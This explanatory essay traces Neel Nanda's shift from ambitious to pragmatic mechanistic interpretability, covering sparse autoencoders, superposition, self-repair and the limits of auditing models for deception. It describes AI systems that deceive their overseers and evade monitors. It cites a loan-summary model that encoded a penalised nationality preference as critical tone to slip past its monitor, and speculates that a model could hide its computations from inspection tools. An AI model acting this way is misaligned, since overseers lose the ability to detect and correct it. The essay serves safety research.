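# Neel Nanda on ambitious and incremental goals for mechanistic interpretability

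## What Nanda hoped interpretability could do in 2022

Mechanistic interpretability uses the numbers inside a neural network to understand or explain its behavior. Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's team in this field. In 2022 he thought it was worth betting that researchers could recover nearly all the algorithms a network has learned, and could then check a powerful AI system for deception before its release. By 2025 he had concluded that this was unlikely to work, and his team turned to narrower goals.

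Nanda studied at Cambridge, did several research internships and then joined the AI company Anthropic. He worked there under Chris Olah, whose research on image models had drawn Nanda to the field. He then left to work independently, and was about to move to DeepMind when he spoke to AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, in February 2023. A few months after he arrived, the head of DeepMind's interpretability team stepped down and Nanda took over. He later told 80,000 Hours that he had been unsure whether he would be any good at it.

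### Reading a program back out of its numbers

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training determines its weights, or parameters, which then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes at each layer for a particular input. Anyone with a copy of the network can read all of these numbers, but nobody knows what they mean, because training adjusts the weights only to improve performance, whether or not a person could understand the result.

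In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares interpreting a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program. A compiler turns source code, which has named variables and a visible structure, into a binary that a machine can run but a human can barely read. Reverse engineers work backwards from the binary to something like the source. In Olah's comparison, a network's weights are the binary and its architecture is the unusual machine that runs it. Nanda adopted the comparison and told AXRP that he held himself to an "extremely high standard": he wanted to know which algorithms a network runs between its input and its output.

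The recovered program would consist of features and circuits. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda describes a feature as a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is Python code" or "this word completes the phrase Eiffel Tower". A circuit is a part of the network that computes later features from earlier ones. One circuit might take the Eiffel Tower feature and produce the feature "is in Paris". Nanda admits there that both terms are fuzzy.

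Some evidence suggested that networks contain such things. Olah's group had found neurons in image models that detected curves, and one that responded to many kinds of pictures connected with Donald Trump. Until then, Nanda had heard only that networks were inscrutable black boxes, an idea he found "extremely depressing".

### The network that learned to add

Nanda later singled out one of his own results among those that had encouraged him. He had trained a single-layer transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. He trained it on about a third of the possible sums. At first it memorised those and failed on the rest. After much more training on the same examples, it abruptly began to get the unseen sums right. Researchers call this change grokking,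 and Nanda wanted to know what had happened inside the network.

The first clue lay in the embedding, the part of the network that converts each input number into a list of activations. When Nanda plotted these lists he saw circles and repeating waves. A Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies, showed that the trained embedding relied on only a few of them. From there he worked out the whole algorithm:

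1. The network converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so each input becomes an angle on a circle, and counting up by 113 leads back to the starting point.
2. It combines the two inputs with the trigonometric identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). Geometrically, this adds the two angles.
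3. For every possible answer c it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when a+b and c differ by a multiple of 113, so the right answer gets the highest score.

A clock face gives a smaller example, with 12 in place of 113 and w equal to 30 degrees. In the sum 9 + 5, the 9 becomes an angle of 270 degrees (cosine 0, sine −1) and the 5 becomes 150 degrees (cosine −0.87, sine 0.5). The identities give the sum a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which is an angle of 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The candidate answer 2 then scores 1, while 3 scores 0.87 and 8, on the opposite side of the dial, scores −1. With 113 positions, neighbours are much closer together, and at the lowest frequency a wrong answer one step away still scores 0.998. Using several frequencies helps because a wrong answer that scores almost as high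 as the right one at one frequency scores much lower at another, so the right answer has a clearly higher total when the network adds up the scores.

Nanda tested this account by deleting whatever the algorithm implied the network did not need, which sometimes improved performance. The account also explained the grokking. The trigonometric method had been forming gradually during the long period when the network still failed on unseen sums, and the sudden improvement came at the end, when the network dropped its memorised answers.

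Nobody had programmed this method or expected it. Many machine learning researchers thought it hopeless even to look for algorithms inside a network, but a person had found a complete one by studying the weights. Still, modular addition has a short exact solution, which a task like writing an essay may not have. Induction heads, a mechanism that Nanda had studied with colleagues at Anthropic, were better evidence that findings from small models carry over to larger ones. These components look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. The researchers first found them in toy transformers with two layers and then, Nanda told AXRP, in every transformer they examined, up to 13 billion parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion. Asked whether insights from small models would hold for far more capable ones, he said he was confused about that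 too, and that it was partly an empirical question with little data.

### Nineteen ways to be useful

In March 2022, about five months before he published the modular addition analysis, Nanda posted *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, a collection of 19 arguments he had heard for why interpretability research could reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. He spent between one and three hours on it and called the thoughts scattered and early. Some of the arguments are scientific, such as that understanding current networks might help predict future ones. Others are political, such as that a clear example of a deceptive model might persuade sceptics or help to coordinate a slowdown.

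Two of the 19 arguments matter most for what came later. In the first, auditing, a developer finishes training a system, inspects it for misalignment (goals or behaviour its makers did not intend), and releases it only if confident that it is safe. In the second, auditing for deception, the auditor looks only for signs that the model is misleading its overseers. Nanda called this "a much lower bar" and thought researchers might manage it by examining random parts of a model and identifying the features and circuits there. He meant it for the case where interpretability turned out harder than he hoped. When a small discussion group scored the arguments, using interpretability to speed up other alignment research came first, auditing for deception second, and full auditing third.

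Nanda thought that looking inside a model could reveal deception even when its behavior was perfect, because training gives a model feedback on its outputs but not on how it represents its thoughts. A model could therefore become extremely good at saying the right thing without ever having had a reason to disguise the computation behind it. He compared this to having his own mind read by sophisticated aliens. Even if he knew they were doing it, he would have no idea how to hide deceptive thoughts from their tools.

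The argument holds only as long as developers keep the tool out of training. If they reward a model for passing the inspection, the model gets feedback on its thoughts, and Nanda expected this pressure to break the tool. Others in the group disagreed on both points. They suggested that a model that expected a scan might learn to follow ready-made habits of thought, so that it could act deceptively without any deceptive reasoning at that moment. They also thought that using the tool during training could catch crude deceivers before they became sophisticated.

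In a comment under the post, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, raised a more practical objection to auditing. He argued that an audit changes nothing if the model is safe, and that if the model is dangerous, the careful developer holds it back while a careless one releases something similar. A year later Shah added that he had undersold auditing, because competitors who know a company audits its models thoroughly may feel less need to race it.

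### Enumerative safety

The most demanding form of audit is enumerative safety, which means showing that a model is safe by listing all of its features and checking that none is dangerous. The term comes from Anthropic's 2022 work on superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Nelson Elhage recognised the idea's importance there, and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, developed it. The idea is attractive because a complete list of features would let researchers say that no feature in the model has a given property, whereas tests can only show how the model behaves on the inputs someone thought to try.

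Even its originators saw that a list of features would not be enough. A model has to represent deception to follow the plot of a novel, so finding a deception feature proves little. They hoped instead to show how a model uses its features, for example that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) called enumerating a complete set of features a "north star" for the group's research and gave it "a significant chance of not working".

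In his own glossary, from December 2022, Nanda defines enumerative safety as the point at which researchers understand every feature and can check them all for undesirable behaviour, and he adds "ambitious!" in brackets. He did not present it as his plan, and the lower bar in his March list, which involves random samples of a model, is much less demanding.

### How optimistic he was

Nanda described his early outlook to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in an interview recorded on 17 and 21 July 2025. He had thought that researchers might come to understand everything important in these models. He had also thought there was "a good chance this fails", but that the chance of getting really far was high enough to make trying worthwhile. He said his view had moved from a low chance that interpretability is an incredibly big deal to a high chance that it is a medium one, but he still believed the original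 attempt had been right.

Nanda's recollection of his hopes matches what he said at the time fairly well. The March 2022 list allows for the possibility that the work would disappoint. In February 2023 he called mechanistic interpretability a promising path, but not obviously the only one. He referred to "the ambitious claims I'm making" about understanding networks in any meaningful sense, and discussed what would follow if they were true. He also described a sliding scale of success. At the bottom, a large team spends two years searching a single system for signs of misalignment, which he thought "reasonably useful, not incredibly useful". Further up, a researcher can form a reasonable idea within a day of whether a system is deceptive. Higher still, other safety researchers can run automatic checks themselves.

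These early statements show that Nanda had doubts from the start, but he gave no odds in them, so they cannot confirm that he thought the chance of great success was low. Despite these doubts, he told AXRP that the core goal of the field was to look at a finished network and be "really good at understanding what it does and why", and he gave no sign then of wanting to settle for less.

### The 2023 criticism

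*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a long post published on 17 August 2023, began as a criticism of Nanda's list and grew into an attack on most of the case for the field. The critic argued that almost anything one might want to do with interpretability is easier to do without it, above all detecting deception, and could not see how reverse-engineering an arbitrary circuit would help. For instance, researchers had worked out how a small language model picks "Mary" over "John" as the last word of a sentence in which John hands her something, but this had taught them nothing about deceit. A deceptive model might not be thinking about deception when auditors examine it, since it may not yet have met an opportunity worth taking.

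The critic thought enumerative safety was bound to fail. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at recognising guns, and inspecting the feature does not show which. Dangerous abilities, such as hacking, arise from many harmless parts working together.

Nanda replied briefly in a later note on his own list. He thought his main point, that interpretability can help in many ways, "basically stands". In response to the criticism itself, he wrote only that he largely agreed with Shah and with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. Ngo had objected that nobody can list the uses of a scientific breakthrough in advance, just as people couldn't have listed the uses of electricity before they knew what it was. Shah saw the research as a bet on new capabilities that others could use to build safety techniques. These are good reasons to do the science,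 but they do little to support the specific hope of auditing a model feature by feature, which the critic had challenged most strongly.

Pressure for practical results was growing within the field as well. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from late 2023 in which Nanda took part, one contributor wanted every research approach either to show increasing success at some useful task or to come with a clear argument for why it would eventually be useful. Nanda's team adopted something close to the first of these standards two years later. In the meantime he went on introducing the field in its original terms, and the change becomes visible in his public statements only in 2025:

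- **March 2022:** he lists 19 ways interpretability could reduce risk and suggests that auditing for deception may be feasible even if the work proves hard.
- **August 2022:** he publishes the modular addition analysis.
- **December 2022:** he defines enumerative safety and marks it as ambitious.
- **February 2023:** he tells AXRP that the core goal is to understand what a finished network does and why.
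- **After August 2023:** he stands by the main point of *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*.
- **July 2024:** Nanda (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, an introductory talk, still gives the field's core hypothesis as the claim that models learn algorithms humans can comprehend.
- **May 2025:** he argues in a post that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI.
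- **July 2025:** he tells 80,000 Hours that the ambitious vision "just hasn't worked out very well".
- **December 2025:** Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explains why his team has given up ambitious reverse-engineering for work it can test on today's models.

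## Why a complete account of a network looks out of reach

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained their team's change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach", although they could not rule out that it would work with more time and investment. They blamed superposition, the persistent error in the main method for undoing it, networks' ability to compensate for damage, and the growing complexity of what models do. In October and November 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had been wrong about superposition, and therefore about much of its work since 2023.

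### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer of a network has only two activations, so that every input becomes a point on a plane, and the network has to represent three features. It can give each feature its own direction, with the directions 120 degrees apart. Feature A points to (0, 1), B to (−0.87, −0.5) and C to (0.87, −0.5). A later layer measures how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each activation by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction and adding the results.

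If only A is present, the activation is (0, 1). The reading for A is 1, and the readings for B and C are −0.5. The network can treat negative readings as zero, which leaves only A. If A and B are both present, the activation is (−0.87, 0.5) and the readings for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network still recovers the right pair, but at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel out and every reading is 0.

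Superposition therefore works when few features are active at once, and most concepts are absent from most texts. It also works better with more dimensions, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for many more directions than dimensions if the directions only need to be almost perpendicular. Such directions barely interfere with one another.

Superposition makes activations hard to interpret. In the example, the second activation goes up with A and down with B or C, so it can't be interpreted on its own. Researchers have found many neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things, and they call these neurons polysemantic. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) interpreted recent evidence as suggesting that networks store concepts in superposition.

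### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the directions overlap, a researcher has to find them before reading anything. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. At Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. An SAE handles an activation x as follows:

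1. **Encode.** It multiplies x by a learned matrix and adds learned offsets. This produces a list with one entry for each direction the SAE has learned, often many times longer than x itself.
2. **Keep a few entries.** It sets negative entries to zero. Some designs keep only a fixed number of the largest.
3. **Rebuild.** It adds up the learned directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each multiplied by its entry f₁, f₂ and so on: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a fixed offset.
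4. **Train.** Over many activations, training adjusts the SAE to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …) as small as possible. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many directions, and λ sets the balance. Designs with a fixed number of entries can do without the second term.

The SAE's training doesn't specify what its directions should mean. Researchers infer a label for each direction from the texts that make its entry large.

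The reconstruction x̂ is never perfect, so the activation x equals x̂ plus an error e. In the example, suppose the SAE has learned A and B but not C. When only C is present, the entries for A and B both come out negative, so the SAE sets them to zero and the whole activation ends up in the error.

Researchers often report the share of variance that an SAE explains, measured after subtracting the average activation. If the share is 90%, the squared length of the error averages 10% of the squared length of the activation. The error is then about 32% (√0.1) as long as a typical activation, which is large enough to contain a whole concept. For example, if an activation consists of ten perpendicular features of equal strength, an SAE can reproduce nine exactly, miss the tenth entirely and still score 90%.

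Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs with lower error for the same number of active entries. Looking back, they could not say what these gains were worth, and asked in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, "And what does lower but still non-zero error mean?" They had no way to tell how low the error needed to be, or what an SAE with a given error could be trusted to do.

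### Dark matter

Researchers can gauge how much the error matters by replacing a model's activations with their reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next word. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), using an SAE with 16 million directions on activations from GPT-4. With the reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted only as well as the team would expect from a model trained with about 10% of its compute.

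Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, thought that many people outside the field did not realise how bad such results were. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at one layer usually cut a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Papers reported loss on a linear scale, which hid the problem because a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0 but is much worse. Studying circuits would mean inserting SAEs at several layers at once. Leo Gao, the OpenAI paper's first author, basically agreed. Nanda also thought the point seemed true, but he found the conversion into compute hard to do well and added that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality".

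The errors also seemed to affect predictions more than their size would suggest. In March 2024 Wes Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions in GPT-2 small with random points at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much, which suggested that SAEs were leaving out information the model specifically used. But later that year Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* with random changes that better resembled real activations, and the SAE errors no longer had an unusually large effect. Gurnee's result is therefore weak evidence that the error contains something important, but the drop in prediction quality does not depend on that comparison.

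In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark tried to predict SAE errors from the original activations with a linear formula, using SAEs of several sizes, mainly on Google's Gemma 2 models. They could predict about half of the error and more than 90% of its length. The unpredictable half seemed to contain fewer features that the SAE had yet to learn, and new SAEs did worse when trained on it than on the predictable half. Larger SAEs also mostly had trouble with the same passages as smaller ones. This suggests that adding more directions will not remove all of the error. One explanation, proposed in Claflin's *Feature Integration Spaces*, is that activations also encode how features combine, in a form that a sum of directions misses.

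Some of the error, though, consists of concepts that the SAE had no room for. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, including Nanda, added entries from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some entries duplicated what the smaller SAE already had. Others improved its reconstruction, so they had captured something that it had left in its error. The entries also did not behave like basic units, which is a further difficulty for anyone who wants a complete list. For example, a second SAE could split an "Einstein" direction into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

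Even the explanations researchers already have need checking. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a dead fish appeared to respond to emotional pictures under the statistical methods standard at the time. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and to state how uncertain it is.

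By December 2025 Nanda's team saw "no signs" that the approximation error would go away. On practical tasks, they considered SAEs good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but often no better than simpler methods when researchers already knew what they wanted to find.

### Trouble beyond the error

A perfect SAE at one layer would still leave a lot unexplained. Networks may spread a feature over several layers, so a tool applied to one layer would capture only part of it. Better tools might deal with this. In 2024 Anthropic introduced crosscoders, which learn a single list of directions for several layers. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark used the output of SAEs from earlier layers to somewhat reduce the half of the SAE error that is harder to remove.

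Self-repair is harder to work around. Researchers often delete part of a network and watch what changes to learn what that part does, but later parts may compensate for the loss. Wang and colleagues saw this in 2022 in the circuit that picks "Mary" over "John" in a small language model. When they disabled the components that copy the right name into the answer, other components began copying it instead. Anyone who looked only at the output would have underestimated how much the disabled components normally contribute.

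Rushing and Nanda found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) that self-repair happens in several families of models and on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from one prompt to the next, sometimes overshooting the original effect, so a researcher can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment. A researcher who knew the backups could disable them too, but finding every backup is part of what the experiment was meant to do.

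The way current models produce answers adds further difficulties. Nanda's modular addition network computed its whole answer in one pass, but a current model may first write thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning. It picks each token partly at random and then reads it back as input. It may also call tools, such as a search engine, whose results could not already be in the network. A circuit that explains one prediction covers only one step of this process. Nanda's team wrote that this dependence on sampling, conversation and tools makes the algorithms significantly more complex, and improving SAEs would not make them simpler.

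The algorithm may also have no simple form. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues studied how Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model, does arithmetic. They found a set of neurons that each recognise a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers lying in a certain range, and make the answers that fit it more likely. Enough of these small effects together usually produce the right answer. They found nothing like the trigonometric method. A researcher can understand the core of the algorithm by describing the most important neurons, but there may be many other rules that each matter in only a few cases, and a complete account would need all of them.

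Nanda told 80,000 Hours that full understanding had not worked out because of "all kinds of complexities and messiness", and compared the field to biology, which has achieved a great deal without the elegant laws of physics. The alternative is to train networks that are internally simpler from the start. His team saw some progress with this approach, but no sign that such methods would become efficient enough for the most capable models.

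### The claim that neurons were legible all along

Nick Cammarata helped produce the evidence for superposition. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, in which a car feature seemed to spread out into unrelated dog neurons. They took it as an example of a concept hidden among others in a network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata called this a mistake. No later part of the network reads the supposed hidden combination, and he knows of no second published circuit of that kind. He also revisited a famous neuron that responds to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he now thinks it detects a V shape common to both.

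Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99–100% of neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories rather than mixing unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several.

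His evidence for language models is more tentative. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He attributes much of the apparent confusion to how neurons develop. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing, and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

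His colleagues followed in November with more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. First they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every pass, and the loss rose by 2.9%. Next they traced what makes each neuron fire and what later neurons do with its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict the neuron's behaviour. That model could tell passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Switching a neuron off and substituting the simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired.

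These results are much better than the field expected a few years ago. In 2023, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure in an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI. But distinguishing the passages that activate a neuron most from random text is a fairly easy test. The first experiment shows that the model can do without most weak activations, but it doesn't show that we understand the strong ones, because those keep their exact values. Bushnaq's complaint about SAEs may also apply, because a 2.9% rise in loss can correspond to a much larger drop in training compute.

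Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached similar conclusions by a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel, but it added the word "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

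The most detailed objection, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of models that aren't split into experts, by a factor of between 1.4 and about 6. Goodfire's own figure also depended on which neurons were counted. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, but they also kept every neuron in another expert that is always on. With that expert included, the share was about 18%, though 12% would be enough if the neurons were selected from a single pool.

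Others doubted the larger claim. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, *MIT Technology Review* reported. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's number and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because labeling a neuron is a small part of explaining what a network does with it. testingthewaters (2026) praised the work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but pointed out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their unpublished architectures. Nanda does not appear to have replied publicly.

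### Which reasons would survive

If Goodfire is right, superposition is much less of an obstacle, though perhaps not everywhere. Messy neurons were never proof of superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways they can arise; for example, features may have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. The neurons that Goodfire studied sit in blocks called MLPs, which read from and add to the residual stream, a running list of numbers that passes through the whole network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where compression is more necessary, but not in the neurons, because having it everywhere would create too much interference.

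The problem of features spread across layers would also shrink. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs between layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. A fact tended to involve many neurons, as Nanda and others had reported in 2023, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

Reading neurons directly would eliminate reconstruction error in the strict sense, because nothing is reconstructed. But it would still leave unexplained the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed and the firing that their descriptions fail to predict. Nanda's question about non-zero error applies to these too.

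Self-repair would remain a problem, because legible neurons can compensate for a missing one as well as obscure neurons can, although the backups might be easier to find. Long reasoning, tool use and the long tail of heuristics would also remain. The counts by inneratom-ai give an idea of how large that tail could be. At 286,000 neurons per token, the model needs 286 million activations to keep its predictions nearly intact over a thousand-token answer, which is more than any person could read. Cammarata wants AI agents to run the experiments at that scale, which is more realistic in late 2026 than it was when Nanda's team gave up the goal. The agents would still have to show that millions of short descriptions add up to an explanation of what the model did.

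## Why partial understanding cannot rule out deception

Nanda hoped that interpretability could help catch deceptive models, and he once believed that nothing else could do so reliably, because a capable AI can fake its words much more easily than its internal processing.

In May 2025, Nanda turned against this argument. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), he wrote that he did not expect current lines of research, with or without interpretability, to produce highly reliable ways of evaluating or monitoring a superintelligence (an AI far smarter than any human).

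The occasion was Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published the month before. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very probably reveal whether a model tends to lie, seek power or fail in other ways. He would "bet strongly" on getting there within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He compared questioning a model about its own deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists, because the answers may be informative but nobody should rely on them.

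Nanda's post originally criticised the claim that interpretability is the only reliable path to detecting deception. He then added a correction and an apology because Amodei had not made so strong a claim. Amodei had said in a footnote that he did not mean to present interpretability as the only tool for reducing risk. Nanda changed the framing but kept the substance, and stressed that he used to hold the position he was criticising.

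Amodei and Nanda still disagree, though partly because they use different standards. Amodei's 2027 goal covers "most" problems. Nanda's standard was high reliability, which he took to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, though he said the exact figure wasn't important. A scan that found 90% of problems would meet Amodei's goal but fall far short of Nanda's standard.

### What an auditor would have to show

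Enumerative safety, with its complete list of features, would have to meet the stricter standard. The case against it has four premises:

1. To rule out deception by inspection, an auditor must account for everything in the network that could carry it.
2. Current methods always leave something out. SAEs have reconstruction error, researchers can misread the features they do find, and Nanda expects a long tail of odd heuristics alongside a network's cleaner structure.
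3. Deception could lie in what is left out, or it could arise from many parts that each look harmless.
4. Nobody can measure how much is missing, because there is no answer key that shows what a network really computes.

Finding no deception in a model therefore does not prove that it is honest. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that researchers would never understand a model well enough to say there were "not enough things I don't understand left to contain the deception".

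Suppose a model has a million features and auditors correctly label 99.9% of them. They still couldn't tell from those labels what the remaining 1,000 features do. Coverage in practice has been much lower. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the researchers had found about 3% at most. The billion is also a guess, and without the true total, auditors can calculate what share of the features they have found are labelled, but not what share of the network they have covered.

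Parts of a model that are harmless on their own can together produce deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a case from another team's research, in which a model summarised loan applications and a second copy of it decided on each loan from the summary. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. An auditor might find features for nationality and critical tone in such a model, but an honest model would also need both, so finding them would not reveal the deception.

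*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* makes the more radical argument that nobody knows how to get from circuits, which describe the steps of a computation, to the beliefs and intentions that deception involves. If that is right, an auditor could not tell from even a complete list of circuits whether a model is deceptive.

Nanda gave two further reasons for doubt. Most of the field's best results come from toy models or older language models, and extending them to the largest models would probably take a great deal of work by other AI systems, which can make mistakes. A clever AI might also learn to arrange its computations so that particular tools cannot read them. Amodei shared Nanda's 2022 worry about training against such tools, and advised developers to treat interpretability like a hidden exam and to be very hesitant about training on its results.

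The argument is weakest on the question of where in a network deception would be found. Nanda guessed, but wasn't sure, that important abilities, including deception, belong to the clean part of a network that researchers can hope to understand. If he is right, a good audit would probably find a deceptive mechanism. The four premises therefore support a narrower conclusion than the title of his post suggests. They show that an auditor learns little from finding nothing, though a positive finding may still be very informative. Nanda was more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, and Amodei thought it the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that an AI is dangerous.

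### Ways to manage with less

Several readers replied to the post with ways to avoid needing a complete account. One challenged the first premise, arguing that if researchers understand 99.9% of a model, they can run only that part, so any deception circuit in the other 0.1% has no effect. The reduced model might still be good enough to do safety research or supervise other models.

This would work if "understand" had its ordinary meaning. Another participant replied that, as far as he knew, no explanation had yet accounted for more than about 20–50% of the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain. Nanda objected to how researchers currently use "understand". When they run a model on SAE reconstructions, they keep the exact strength of every feature, and those numbers may carry information that the labels leave out, which Nanda called smuggling. For instance, a feature labelled "Python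 code" might have a strength of 0.70 on one input and 0.71 on another. If later layers respond differently to the two values, the model is using information that nobody has explained.

Nanda accepted that a stricter definition might solve the problem. He would still worry about what emerges when many individually understandable parts work together, and he thought there was a more than 0.1% chance that a superintelligence could hide something in a system people think they understand. But he described these as pedantic points, and said his real concern was whether anyone could reach 99.9%. The proposal shows that an auditor need not explain everything, provided the model still works without the unexplained part. That condition is a long way from being met, judging by how much worse GPT-4 predicted text when it ran on SAE reconstructions.

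Another reader thought a rough measurement would be enough. In this view, a very capable AI that is already close to aligned will either pretend to be aligned while protecting its own goals or help its developers make each successor better aligned than the last. Interpretability would then only have to show whether deception is high and rising or low and falling. The reader admitted that this rests on two further assumptions, and that the problem could become very hard if either is false.

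This is a much less demanding standard than enumerative safety, and random checks might meet it if a deceptive model schemes often enough. But the measurement is only useful if a low reading means there is little deception. If the deception lies where the tool can't detect it, a dangerous model gets the same reading as an honest one.

The most practical suggestion involved probes, simple classifiers trained to read one concept from a model's activations. A reader pointed out that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had quickly built a probe for strategic deception that was 95–99% accurate. Nanda replied that he would be "shocked" if probes could give more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar kinds of data and new generations of models. He thought that level of confidence might be possible for a well-studied model on familiar kinds of data, though even then 99.9% would be impressive.

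Even a probe that is 99% accurate can miss deception and raise many false alarms. Suppose a model gives a million answers, 100 of them deceptive, and the probe judges both honest and deceptive answers correctly 99% of the time. It catches 99 deceptive answers, misses one, and raises 9,999 false alarms. These numbers are invented, but the proportions will be similar whenever deception is rare. People can investigate the false alarms, although that takes effort. The missed answer is the greater danger if a single successful deception could be catastrophic.

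Accuracy figures also depend on having examples that researchers can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Six months after the post, Smith and colleagues argued that the field lacks such examples. The deception that matters most for safety is strategic, meaning the model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. Many test cases may be simpler. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining works, without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may just be reacting to the name. Smith and colleagues would also guess that the loan model had learned a reflex and was not planning to conceal anything.

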